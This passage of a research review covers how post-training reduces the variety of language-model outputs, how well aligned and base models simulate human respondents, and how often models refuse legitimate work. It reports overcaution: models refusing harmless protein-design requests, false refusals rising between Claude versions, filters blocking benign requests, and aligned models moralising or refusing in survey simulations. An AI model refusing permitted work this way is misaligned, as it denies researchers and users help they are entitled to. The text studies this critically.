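If the two answers were equally likely before training, only their rewards make one more likely than the other afterwards. With a beta of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes the answer with the higher reward more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

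Answers with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities, so a correct but unusual solution to a mathematics problem remains less likely than an equally correct common one, whatever beta is.

When the answer that was less likely before training has the larger reward, the two answers become equally likely at one value of beta. In the invented example, that value is about 1.16 for the balanced answer and each kind of advocacy. With a smaller beta, the balanced answer becomes more common than each kind of advocacy, and with a larger beta it remains less common. Training can therefore preserve several kinds of answer, but a beta large enough to do so may also preserve poor ones. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings, such as a small beta or equal rewards for every correct answer, often make a single kind of answer the optimum. Reversing the direction of the KL term,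 a popular remedy, doesn't reliably help.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to narrow outputs to the goal of maximizing average reward. Without a penalty, a model maximizes that average by always giving the highest-scoring answer. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by its probability, so that common answers receive less reward.

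Raters may add to the problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that feels familiar. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to call an answer more helpful if a base model considered it more probable. They describe this as a bonus for typical text:

reward = true quality + alpha × log(base probability)

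They estimated alpha at 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. With this bonus, preference tuning raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + alpha / beta, which favours responses that were already more likely. Suppose a base model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. With an alpha of 0.57, the split becomes 70/30 if beta is 0.5 and 94/6 if beta is 0.1. Real rewards have other scales, so these figures are only illustrative, but the same mechanism could turn a slight preference for 7 into a strong one.

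Part of alpha may reflect quality, since clear and fluent answers are both more helpful and more probable. Human taste also can't explain all of the narrowing, because for many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, nobody compared the two answers.

### Narrow training examples

Fine-tuning can narrow the range of a model's answers before preference tuning begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 through each training stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version was fine-tuned on answers from two other models, and the Instruct version on a broader mix. The RL-Zero version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

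| Change in variety (% of the base model's) | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model, and fine-tuning it on broader examples restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. DPO then removed much of the variety that remained. The choice of examples affected when the loss happened, but both models ended up with about a third of the original variety.

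Under the theory, training without a KL penalty should cause extreme narrowing, but the RL-Zero models were trained without one and kept nearly all of the base model's variety. This is probably because their training stopped far short of the optimum. They solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

Post-training can reduce variety more in larger models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers used the entropy of the labels to measure variety. Variety increased with size among base models but decreased with size among aligned models. When the researchers fine-tuned models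 themselves, using more examples also reduced variety. They think that the examples cover a narrow range of content, which larger models copy more faithfully.

If uniform training examples narrow what a model writes, varied examples should widen it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small aligned models on human solutions to programming problems. Before fine-tuning, some of the models repeated themselves more than human programmers did, and others less. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level, and it had the same effect with survey answers.

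Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the variety of a model's answers can differ from that of the human data. They measure variety by the probability that two answers to the same prompt are identical. The model's probability can't differ from the human data's by more than the square root of the KL divergence between the human data and the model. This is reassuring for short answers, but for a story the divergence adds up over hundreds of tokens, and once it reaches 1 the limit no longer rules anything out.

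### Was the lost variety worth keeping?

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that post-training mostly removes bad answers and merges the good ones. They tested Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open questions from community forums. GPT-4 rated how helpful each of the base model's answers was and whether the aligned model's answer covered its content. Base answers with content missing from the aligned answer were usually unhelpful. The helpful base answers mostly made points that the aligned model had combined into a single long answer.

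The positions changed in a similar way. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the aligned model mostly presented both sides and did so consistently. Lake and colleagues describe this as a change from variety across answers to variety within one answer. The second kind is more convenient for someone who wants to know the arguments.

Their own figures suggest that answers can improve without losing so much variety. They also tested the base model with three sample exchanges in its prompt.

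| Llama 2 7B, controversial questions | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Word overlap between answers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| Base with sample exchanges | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
| Aligned | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |

The sample exchanges produced about 70% of the gain in helpfulness but only about a third of the increase in overlap. Longer answers share more words anyway, so this comparison may exaggerate how much variety post-training removed.

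Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among the correct answers alone. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained when they excluded wrong answers, so nearly all the lost variety was in wrong answers. The remaining share was 38% on another programming set, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% for instructions with precise format requirements. Lake and colleagues' explanation therefore fits some tasks well and others poorly.

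### Fiction and argument

Losing variety matters more in stories than in answers about opinions, because one answer can summarize five opinions but one story can't replace five different ones. When Karouzos and colleagues gave the Olmo models story prompts, the base model's 16 attempts amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories. After post-training, this fell to about 2.6. The vocabulary became more varied, so the stories had become more alike in what they were about, not in their wording.

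A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the aligned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge is itself aligned and may be biased toward such stories, but base models' writing does often drift off topic or become incoherent. RL-Zero kept all of the base model's variety, and its stories won only about half of their comparisons.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. The study used 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers and stories people had posted there. Raters read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story came from a model, raters chose a different model's story over a human one 91% of the time.

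The researchers then automated the comparison to cover all the models. When the first story was by a person, the method picked another person's story only 31% of the time and a model's story otherwise. The leading models seem to write near the middle of what people write, and a typical human story is closer to that middle than to another human story.

Comparing a single model's stories with the human ones is a little unfair, because the human stories came from many authors, and one author's stories might also resemble each other. But different models' stories were alike too, so switching between models won't provide the variety of a forum. The study also can't show how much of the sameness comes from post-training, because the researchers left out the base Olmo, as its stories were incoherent and too long. Among the Olmo versions they tested, the one with only supervised fine-tuning repeated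 its own plots least.

The change that Lake and colleagues describe is itself a problem for political argument. A speechwriter who asks for ideas on rent control may want one draft that expresses a tenant's anger and another that expresses a landlord's worry. An answer that fairly reports both views isn't written in either voice. On a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think version of Olmo lost 78% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't show which viewpoints disappeared.

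None of these experiments measures how many different arguments a model can make for one side, which is what a speechwriter would most want to know. Writers who already have a voice in mind can describe it in the prompt. The narrowing is a bigger problem when they want the model to suggest a voice, or when thousands of people send the model the same vague request.

### Getting the variety back

The easiest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. In a method Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling, the prompt also asks for the probability of each answer, for example by requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. This should produce a typical range of jokes, rather than the single most typical joke that a request for one tends to produce. They tested the method on models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

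| Variety score (0 to 100) | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers per request | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

In one experiment, verbalized sampling recovered about 67% of the base model's variety, which supports the view that post-training mostly suppresses what a model could write. But most of the gain in the table comes from asking for five answers, and asking for their probabilities adds less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better than asking Llama 8B or GPT-4o for all the answers. The method also lowers quality, mainly in smaller models. Larger models gained more variety and lost less quality, and a version that had the model reason first improved their writing.

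Tests of other remedies on 2026 models are less encouraging. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and asked for one as different as possible. The models repeated their own plots less, but their stories were still much more like each other than like human ones. The researchers also raised the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, on the smaller Olmo models. This helped the version with only supervised fine-tuning but made little difference after preference tuning. They didn't test verbalized sampling, so it's still unclear how well it works on models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

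Another approach, from *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), switches between a base model and its aligned version within a single answer. In the most successful variant, the aligned model supplies punctuation and formatting. The base model supplies the next word when its prediction is uncertain, because many continuations are reasonable at those points, and the aligned model supplies the rest. A threshold controls how often the base model is used.

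Pairing a base model with an aligned one improved a combined measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the best alternative that needed no retraining, in tests with small Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models. Four expert annotators found the mixed answers more varied than the aligned model's in 79% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 64% on another, and also rated them higher for quality. Longer stories produced this way varied more in their turning points and emotional intensity, at similar quality. Pairing two aligned models instead gained almost nothing, so the variety must come from the base model.

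The method requires the weights of both models, so only the companies that make Claude, GPT and Gemini could use it on those models. Answers also tend to break off early when the threshold strongly favours variety. Mixing could weaken refusals, because the base model contributes most at the beginning of an answer and the first words can determine whether a model refuses, and Wang and colleagues recommend using the method with a content filter. In a test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, 15% of answers were clearly different, compared with 8% for the better of two ordinary sampling methods, so most answers were still alike.

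Developers can also preserve variety by changing how they train the model. Springer and colleagues put short labels for topic, type of text, events and characters in front of each pretraining document. During fine-tuning, the model learned to write answers that fit given labels, but its way of choosing labels didn't change. In use, the model first picks labels with the variety it learned in pretraining, then writes to fit them. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base and fine-tuned models. However, developers have to add the labels before pretraining, so the method can't restore variety to an existing model.

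GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes only the reward. It sets the rewards for answers above a chosen quality threshold so that all of them are equally likely at the optimum, which gives rarer answers a larger bonus. For the two jokes that began at 60% and 40%, with a beta of 0.5, an extra reward of 0.2 for the rarer one would bring both to 50%. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes related methods that keep rare but good answers in the preference data or reward novelty and surprise directly. All of these methods depend on recognizing a good answer. That is easy when a program can check the result, but a reward model that gives higher scores to pleasant poems could put the most original ones below the threshold.

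## Are aligned models worse at standing in for people?

It depends on what the model has to predict and how researchers get its answer. Base models are usually better at predicting what a particular person will do next, especially when the prompt shows what that person did before. Large aligned models are better at estimating what percentage of a population holds an opinion, as long as researchers ask them for percentages. These comparisons all measure the effect of post-training as a whole. One study also counts refusals, but none isolates the effect of refusal training.

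### Why researchers simulate people

Surveys and experiments with real people are slow and expensive, so researchers use language models to test a questionnaire before sending it out, estimate the views of groups with few respondents, or guess how the public would react to a policy. Many social scientists call this silicon sampling.

Unlike an assistant, a model that stands in for people has to give each answer about as often as they do, including the mistaken and unpleasant ones. Suppose 60% of voters support a tax and 40% oppose it. A model that always answers "support" has the best chance of guessing any one voter's answer, but a pollster who used it to simulate 1,000 voters would find unanimous support. Post-training rewards good answers and makes a model's answers more alike, which is reason to expect it to make models worse at standing in for people.

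### Predicting people in psychology experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Psych-201, a collection of records from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones. The model reads the transcript, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each response the person made.

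The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over responses, so lower is better. The best model, the base version of Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 1.557, which means it typically assigned a probability of about 21% to what the person did.

In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model predicted people's behavior better than its post-trained version in almost every pair, but the differences were small. Binz and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the base model beat one from the instruction-tuned model about 53% of the time.

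However, the gap has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people over the same generations, so the widening gap comes from post-training.

More predictable output can't fully explain why aligned models predict people's choices less well than base models. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% scores 0.61 on average, and one that gives it 95% scores 0.93, where lower is better. But both models rank A first, so both would guess correctly 70% of the time. If post-training only made models more confident, aligned models would guess at least as accurately as base models. In experiments with a fixed set of options, they guessed less accurately. Post-training must therefore also change which answer the model ranks first, and making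 the output more random wouldn't undo that.

The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with rules of thumb, that base models pick these up from human text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the training.

They also tried adding each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt. This made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. One reason may be that the transcript already shows how the person behaves, so a description adds little.

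### Repeated games and single decisions

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a much larger advantage for base models in games with several rounds. The study compared how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted 10,050 human decisions. In one game, two players bargain by taking turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value every round. In another, a seller recommends products of varying quality to the same buyer 20 times. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game so far, then correlated the probability it assigned to "accept" (or "buy", or "cooperate") with what people did.

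| Task | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Two-choice games, ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Two-choice games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models matched people's decisions more closely than their aligned versions did in 213 of the 235 comparisons in the games with several rounds. Some of the gaps were large. In bargaining, the base Llama 3.1 70B's predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions, while the aligned version's had a correlation of −0.27, which means the aligned version tended to rate acceptance as more likely for the offers that people tended to reject.

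The prompt format doesn't explain this. Base models still won about five times as often whether both models received plain text or the aligned model's chat format. Telling the models to play a selfish or emotional person didn't eliminate the difference either.

The count of 213 wins slightly overstates the base models' advantage. Shapira and colleagues left out a pair if either model put too little probability on the permitted answers, or if both models predicted people poorly. Without these filters, base models won 380 of 480 comparisons, or 79% instead of 91%. The base models also weren't good predictors in absolute terms. Only four of the 480 comparisons included a model that reached a correlation of 0.5, which would account for a quarter of the variation in people's choices.

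Aligned models won when there was only one decision to make. They also won more comparisons than base models in the first round of the longer games (bargaining, persuasion and negotiation), by 130 to 88. From the second round on, base models won 169 comparisons and aligned models won 13.

Shapira and colleagues explain this with a distinction from economics. A normative theory is about how people should act, and a descriptive one is about how they do act. In a simple game played once, people come fairly close to the textbook solution, so a model that predicts how people should act also predicts how they do act. Over several rounds, people bluff, hold grudges and return favours, so the textbook solution predicts their behaviour poorly. The researchers could check part of this explanation for the one-round games by calculating the Nash equilibrium, the combination of strategies from which no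 player can gain by deviating alone. Human choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, compared with averages of 0.41 for the aligned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models' predictions.

But "normative" here refers both to behavior people approve of and to equilibrium play in a game. Raters in preference tuning approve of cooperation and fairness, whereas the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is to betray the other player. So a model being closer to equilibrium isn't evidence that it expects people to be nice. Evidence that aligned models overestimate cooperation in the longer games would support the explanation more directly.

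A simpler account is that base models make better use of the history in the prompt. Given a record of nine rounds, a base model predicts the tenth by continuing the document. This would also fit the results from Psych-201, where every transcript contains the person's earlier responses. Scoring only the first response in each Psych-201 session would show whether the base models' advantage also disappears there when the prompt contains no earlier responses.

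The people in these games played against language models, usually without knowing it, and might have behaved differently with human opponents. All the model pairs have public weights, so the leading closed models remain untested.

### Estimating what a population thinks

In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how whole groups answer. Their benchmark combines 20 data sets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. They tested 45 models on single questions without any history.

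The score compares a model's error with the error of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of a uniform guess)

The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and real shares. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a uniform guess scores 0. If people split 80/20 on a two-option question, a uniform guess of 50/50 has an error of 0.30. A model that predicts 70/30 has an error of 0.10 and scores 67. A model that predicts 100/0 has an error of 0.20 and scores 33, although it picks the right majority option.

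The formula fails when people are almost evenly divided, because it divides by the error of a uniform guess, which is then close to zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average error of a uniform guess over the whole data set. The last column below uses an invented average of 0.30.

| People's answers | Prediction | Error | Score, question's own baseline | Score, data set's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
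| 80/20 | 70/30 | 0.10 | 67 | 67 |
| 80/20 | 100/0 | 0.20 | 33 | 33 |
| 55/45 | 50/50 | 0.05 | 0 | 83 |
| 55/45 | 100/0 | 0.45 | −800 | −50 |

Post-training helped most on questions where people agreed, by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means all answers are equally common. With two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24. Above that level, the base models did better on average. Hu and colleagues estimate that the narrower answers of aligned models reduced performance by 1.7 points overall, while other effects of post-training, probably better instruction following, improved it by 6.5.

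A model can score well on divided questions without any information about how people answer them. One that always guesses 50/50 would score 83 on the 55/45 question in the table, but −50 on a question that people answer 95/5. Many base models had overall scores near zero, so some of them may have scored well on divided questions only because their predictions were close to uniform.

Overall, the best aligned models did far better than the best base models, but the smaller aligned models often did worse than their own base versions.

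| Model | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not public | 40.8 |

Claude's lead over the best base model, Olmo 2 32B, doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's base model. The fairest comparison is between a base model and its own post-trained version, where post-training raised scores by up to about 15 points in large models.

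### Why the three studies disagree

The results differ mainly because the researchers read off the answers in different ways. Binz, Shapira and their colleagues took token probabilities from both kinds of model. For SimBench, the researchers took token probabilities from base models but asked aligned models to state percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for the other. When they also tried token probabilities with aligned models, every one they tested did much worse, often scoring far below zero. So aligned models look poor in all three studies when their answers are read from token probabilities.

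An aligned model playing a voter may put nearly all its probability on "support", yet correctly estimate, when asked, that 40% of voters are opposed. The model still has the information about people after post-training, just as Qwen still has the facts it withholds, but its answers when playing a person no longer reflect that information.

This also explains why the base models' advantage grew with size in the bargaining games, while the largest models gained the most from post-training in SimBench. Stating sensible percentages takes both knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, and small aligned models seem to lack one or the other.

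The type of task has a separate effect. Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities throughout, and aligned models still did better than base models on single decisions. So post-training can help with a question that has no history, even when the model isn't asked to state percentages.

| Study | Prediction | History in the prompt | Answer from aligned models | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
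| Binz and colleagues | One person's next response | Yes | Token probabilities | Base, slightly |
| Shapira and colleagues, several rounds | One person's next decision | Yes | Token probabilities | Base, clearly |
| Shapira and colleagues, single decisions | Share of people choosing an option | No | Token probabilities | Aligned |
| Hu and colleagues | Share of people choosing each option | No | Stated percentages | Aligned if large, often base if small |

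A base model could also state percentages if its prompt included a few worked examples, but this comparison is missing. If the base model then matched its aligned version, the advantage of large aligned models in surveys would come from how they are asked, not from anything they learned about people in post-training.

### Refusals and respectable answers

Surveys often ask about subjects on which an assistant has learned to be careful. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) gave unfinished statements to six pairs of base and aligned models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Each statement was by a person who likes, dislikes or is indifferent to some group. A typical statement introduces a Republican who dislikes Democrats and stops where the person is about to give an opinion of them.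 The statements covered 450 combinations of speaker, group and attitude, and GPT-4o classified the models' continuations.

The base models refused 2% of the time, and the aligned models up to ten times as often. Given the same prompt, about 40% of the aligned models' continuations moralised, compared with 1% of the base models'. About two thirds of the aligned models' continuations contained remarks by an AI assistant. One such reply praised the speaker's respect for Asian people and then warned against reducing a group to a single statement. Telling the models not to editorialise or respond as an AI cut the share of replies with such remarks to just under a quarter. But refusals became more common, so some of the models seem to have refused instead of commenting.

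Even with that instruction, the aligned models' opinions often didn't match the attitude in the prompt. One third of the prompts described dislike. About a third of the base models' continuations included something negative, but only 9% of the aligned models' did, so the aligned models expressed dislike in at most about a quarter of the cases that called for it. The two kinds of model behaved much more similarly when the speaker liked the group.

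A simulated survey with these aligned models would underestimate prejudice, which some researchers want to measure. Lyman and colleagues describe refusals and moral lectures as known effects of refusal training, but the base and aligned models they paired differ by all of post-training, not just refusal training. Their test also checked only whether the models did the task, not whether real people would have answered similarly. Lyman and colleagues don't recommend base models for everything, because base models have trouble with complex instructions.

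Models can lean toward socially desirable answers even on multiple-choice questions, where they can't add a lecture. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, simulated 5,441 Americans with the demographic profile of a 2020 election survey and asked them ten of its questions, including whether the government should spend more, less or the same on helping people pay for health insurance. The answers from two Llama models and GPT-4.1 mini clustered on the socially desirable options more than real people's did.

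Asking what "this respondent" would think, together with more neutral wording, brought two of the three models closer to the survey responses. Asking for sincerity or careful analysis had no consistent effect. Most of the improvements held only for some questions, so a researcher can't assume they will carry over to a new survey.

Chapala and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show that post-training caused the bias. Whenever one answer was more socially desirable, left-leaning respondents also favoured it more, so the bias could partly be the political lean that other studies have measured. Questions on which left and right hardly differ would help separate social desirability from political lean, but only a couple of the ten were like that.

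Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measure the tendency more directly by giving a model the same personality questionnaire twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make a good impression, and comparing the scores. They also built a version of it that offers pairs of equally flattering statements, so that a model can't choose the one that looks better.

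Aligned models also do badly on unusual views and traits. Even the five best models in SimBench often did worse than a uniform guess on belief in conspiracies and on Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training makes it harder for models to simulate people who hold such views. The models also did worse at predicting specific groups than whole populations on questions where the groups differ a lot. The largest drop, almost 10 points, was for groups defined by how religious they are.

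### Training a model to imitate people

Further training can also make a model more like people, depending on what the training rewards. Centaur is a Llama model that researchers fine-tuned on participants' responses in Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201, whether or not those responses were sensible. On experiments that weren't in the training data, fine-tuning improved the model's predictions of people by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, more than twice the size of the decline caused by instruction tuning.

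The benefit carried over only partly to SimBench's broader mix of questions. The table compares Centaur and its smaller version, Minitaur, with the ordinary Llama models.

| SimBench score | Base | Trained on experiments | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 14.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 8.5 | 16.6 |

For the small model, training on human behaviour clearly worked best. For the large one, ordinary post-training scored twice as high, though it again had the advantage of stated percentages. Hu and colleagues think ordinary post-training helps on questions where people agree, while Centaur's training preserves the base model's ability to represent disagreement. A model that combined the two might do better than either.

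Researchers can also train models directly on survey results. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trains a model to reproduce the percentage of people who chose each answer to American opinion questions. On whether more spending on education should be a priority, for example, the target was 54% for "a top priority", 34% for "important, but not a top priority", and 12% for the other two answers combined.

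This training reduced the average distance between a small aligned Llama's answers and people's from 0.22 to 0.13 on new questions. Adjusting only the temperature, which doesn't change how the model ranks the answers, reduced it to 0.17, so a good part of this model's error was overconfidence, which is easy to correct. But when Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, the model lost its ability to write creatively, so it makes sense to keep a separate copy of a model for simulation.

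### Choosing a model

A researcher who wants to know what percentage of a population holds some view should ask a large aligned model to estimate it, rather than have the model play one respondent after another. A base model or one like Centaur is better for predicting someone's next move from a record of earlier ones, and the researcher should take its answers from the token probabilities. Shapira and colleagues found that base models need a rigid answer format for this. With a looser one, such as "Answer:", the models put less than a tenth of their probability on the permitted answers.

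A base model is also the safer choice for writing opinions that an assistant would soften or refuse to express. An aligned model is good enough for simulating people in simple one-off games and gambles. If only a small model is available, its base version or a specially trained version will usually work better than the aligned one. Companies don't offer base versions of the leading closed models, so the choice is often between a very capable aligned model and a weaker base model.

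Even the best models replace only a few respondents. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate. On 961 questions from older surveys, 16 models matched samples of 6 to 23 people. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked highest at 23, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 21. If the true split is 60/40, a sample of 23 people typically misses by about 10 percentage points. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49.

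Some errors were much larger than average. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error on the older surveys, and the model did worst on populations that write less online. A second model isn't a useful check, because the models make the same mistakes. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, and all 16 models together were only as informative as 25 respondents.

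Models are more useful in combination with real answers. A researcher can treat the model's estimate as extra respondents:

combined estimate = (n × survey result + r × model's estimate) / (n + r)

Here n is the number of people interviewed and r is the number of respondents the model is worth. If 55% of 100 respondents support a policy and a model worth 25 respondents estimates 65%, the combined estimate is 57%, about as accurate as a survey of 125 people. Putting real results in the prompt also helps. For subgroups such as young voters, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 27 respondents by itself and 163 when the prompt included the result for the whole population.

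How much accuracy a researcher needs depends on the purpose. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, from confirmatory research, which tests them. They point out that researchers have little guidance on when simulations allow valid conclusions about people. A pollster can use a model worth 20 respondents to find a confusing question in a draft, but not to find out who is ahead in a close election. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, a poll that asked the same question a few weeks earlier was worth 286 respondents, several times as many as any model without real answers in its prompt.

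## Which legitimate tasks do refusals obstruct, and what is used instead?

Leading models rarely refuse everyday questions now, but several often refuse professional work in biology and computer security. When work needs abusive, frightening or one-sided text, models often soften it instead of openly declining to write it. People who can't get the help they need can turn to a base model, an open-weight model or, in a few fields, a less restricted version of a leading model. Most measurements are of finished products, so they combine the effects of post-training with those of the filters that companies run around their models. Only one study, on small models, isolates the effect of refusal training.

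### Everyday requests

*HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, collected 3,600 answers from each of four models and counted those that openly declined and gave no useful information. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, declined 0.44% of the time, or about 16 answers, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

Models refuse harmless questions more often when the questions sound dangerous. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a harder collection. XSTest dates from 2023 and developers know it well, so the low figures may partly reflect training on that kind of question. FalseReject contains only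 requests that look unsafe, so its figures don't show how often users meet refusals in ordinary use.

In June 2026, Anthropic also reported that its own tests found very low rates of false refusals for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. For the later Claude Opus 5, it reported one of the lowest rates of any recent model.

But filters separate from the model also block harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, another collection of harmless requests that look unsafe, Jordan found that a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5, while the model itself refused 6.2%. A company can therefore truthfully report that its model refuses less even if its customers have just as many harmless requests turned away.

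### Biology research

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests about designing and analysing proteins on a computer. The requests come in sets of three that ask for the same task with different targets. The harmless version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the dual-use version a toxin or a tightly controlled microbe. The test also includes 15 openly harmful requests that every model should refuse.

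| Requests refused | Harmless | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Grok and Gemini refused almost all of the openly harmful requests and less than 4% of the harmless ones, so a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing ordinary research. Claude's false refusals more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use and openly harmful request. Of the 23 requests that only Opus 4.7 usually refused, 21 were harmless.

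Refusal rates also varied by task. Even when the target was an ordinary human protein, the four Claude models in the test refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. When a model runs a chain of design tools by itself, one refused step can stop the whole job.

Weidener and colleagues think the Claude figures reflect Anthropic's service rather than the model alone. Nearly all the refusals had the same stated reason, and every refusal of an openly harmful request came from a filter. When the researchers tried different system prompts on a subset of the requests, Claude's refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models changed by 27 to 87.

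The researchers rank models by how much more often the models refuse dual-use requests than harmless ones. A model therefore scores higher for refusing every request about a toxin, even though a protein that binds to a toxin could lead to a treatment. Gemini scores badly on this measure, but a scientist working on an antidote might reasonably prefer it.

### Defending computer networks

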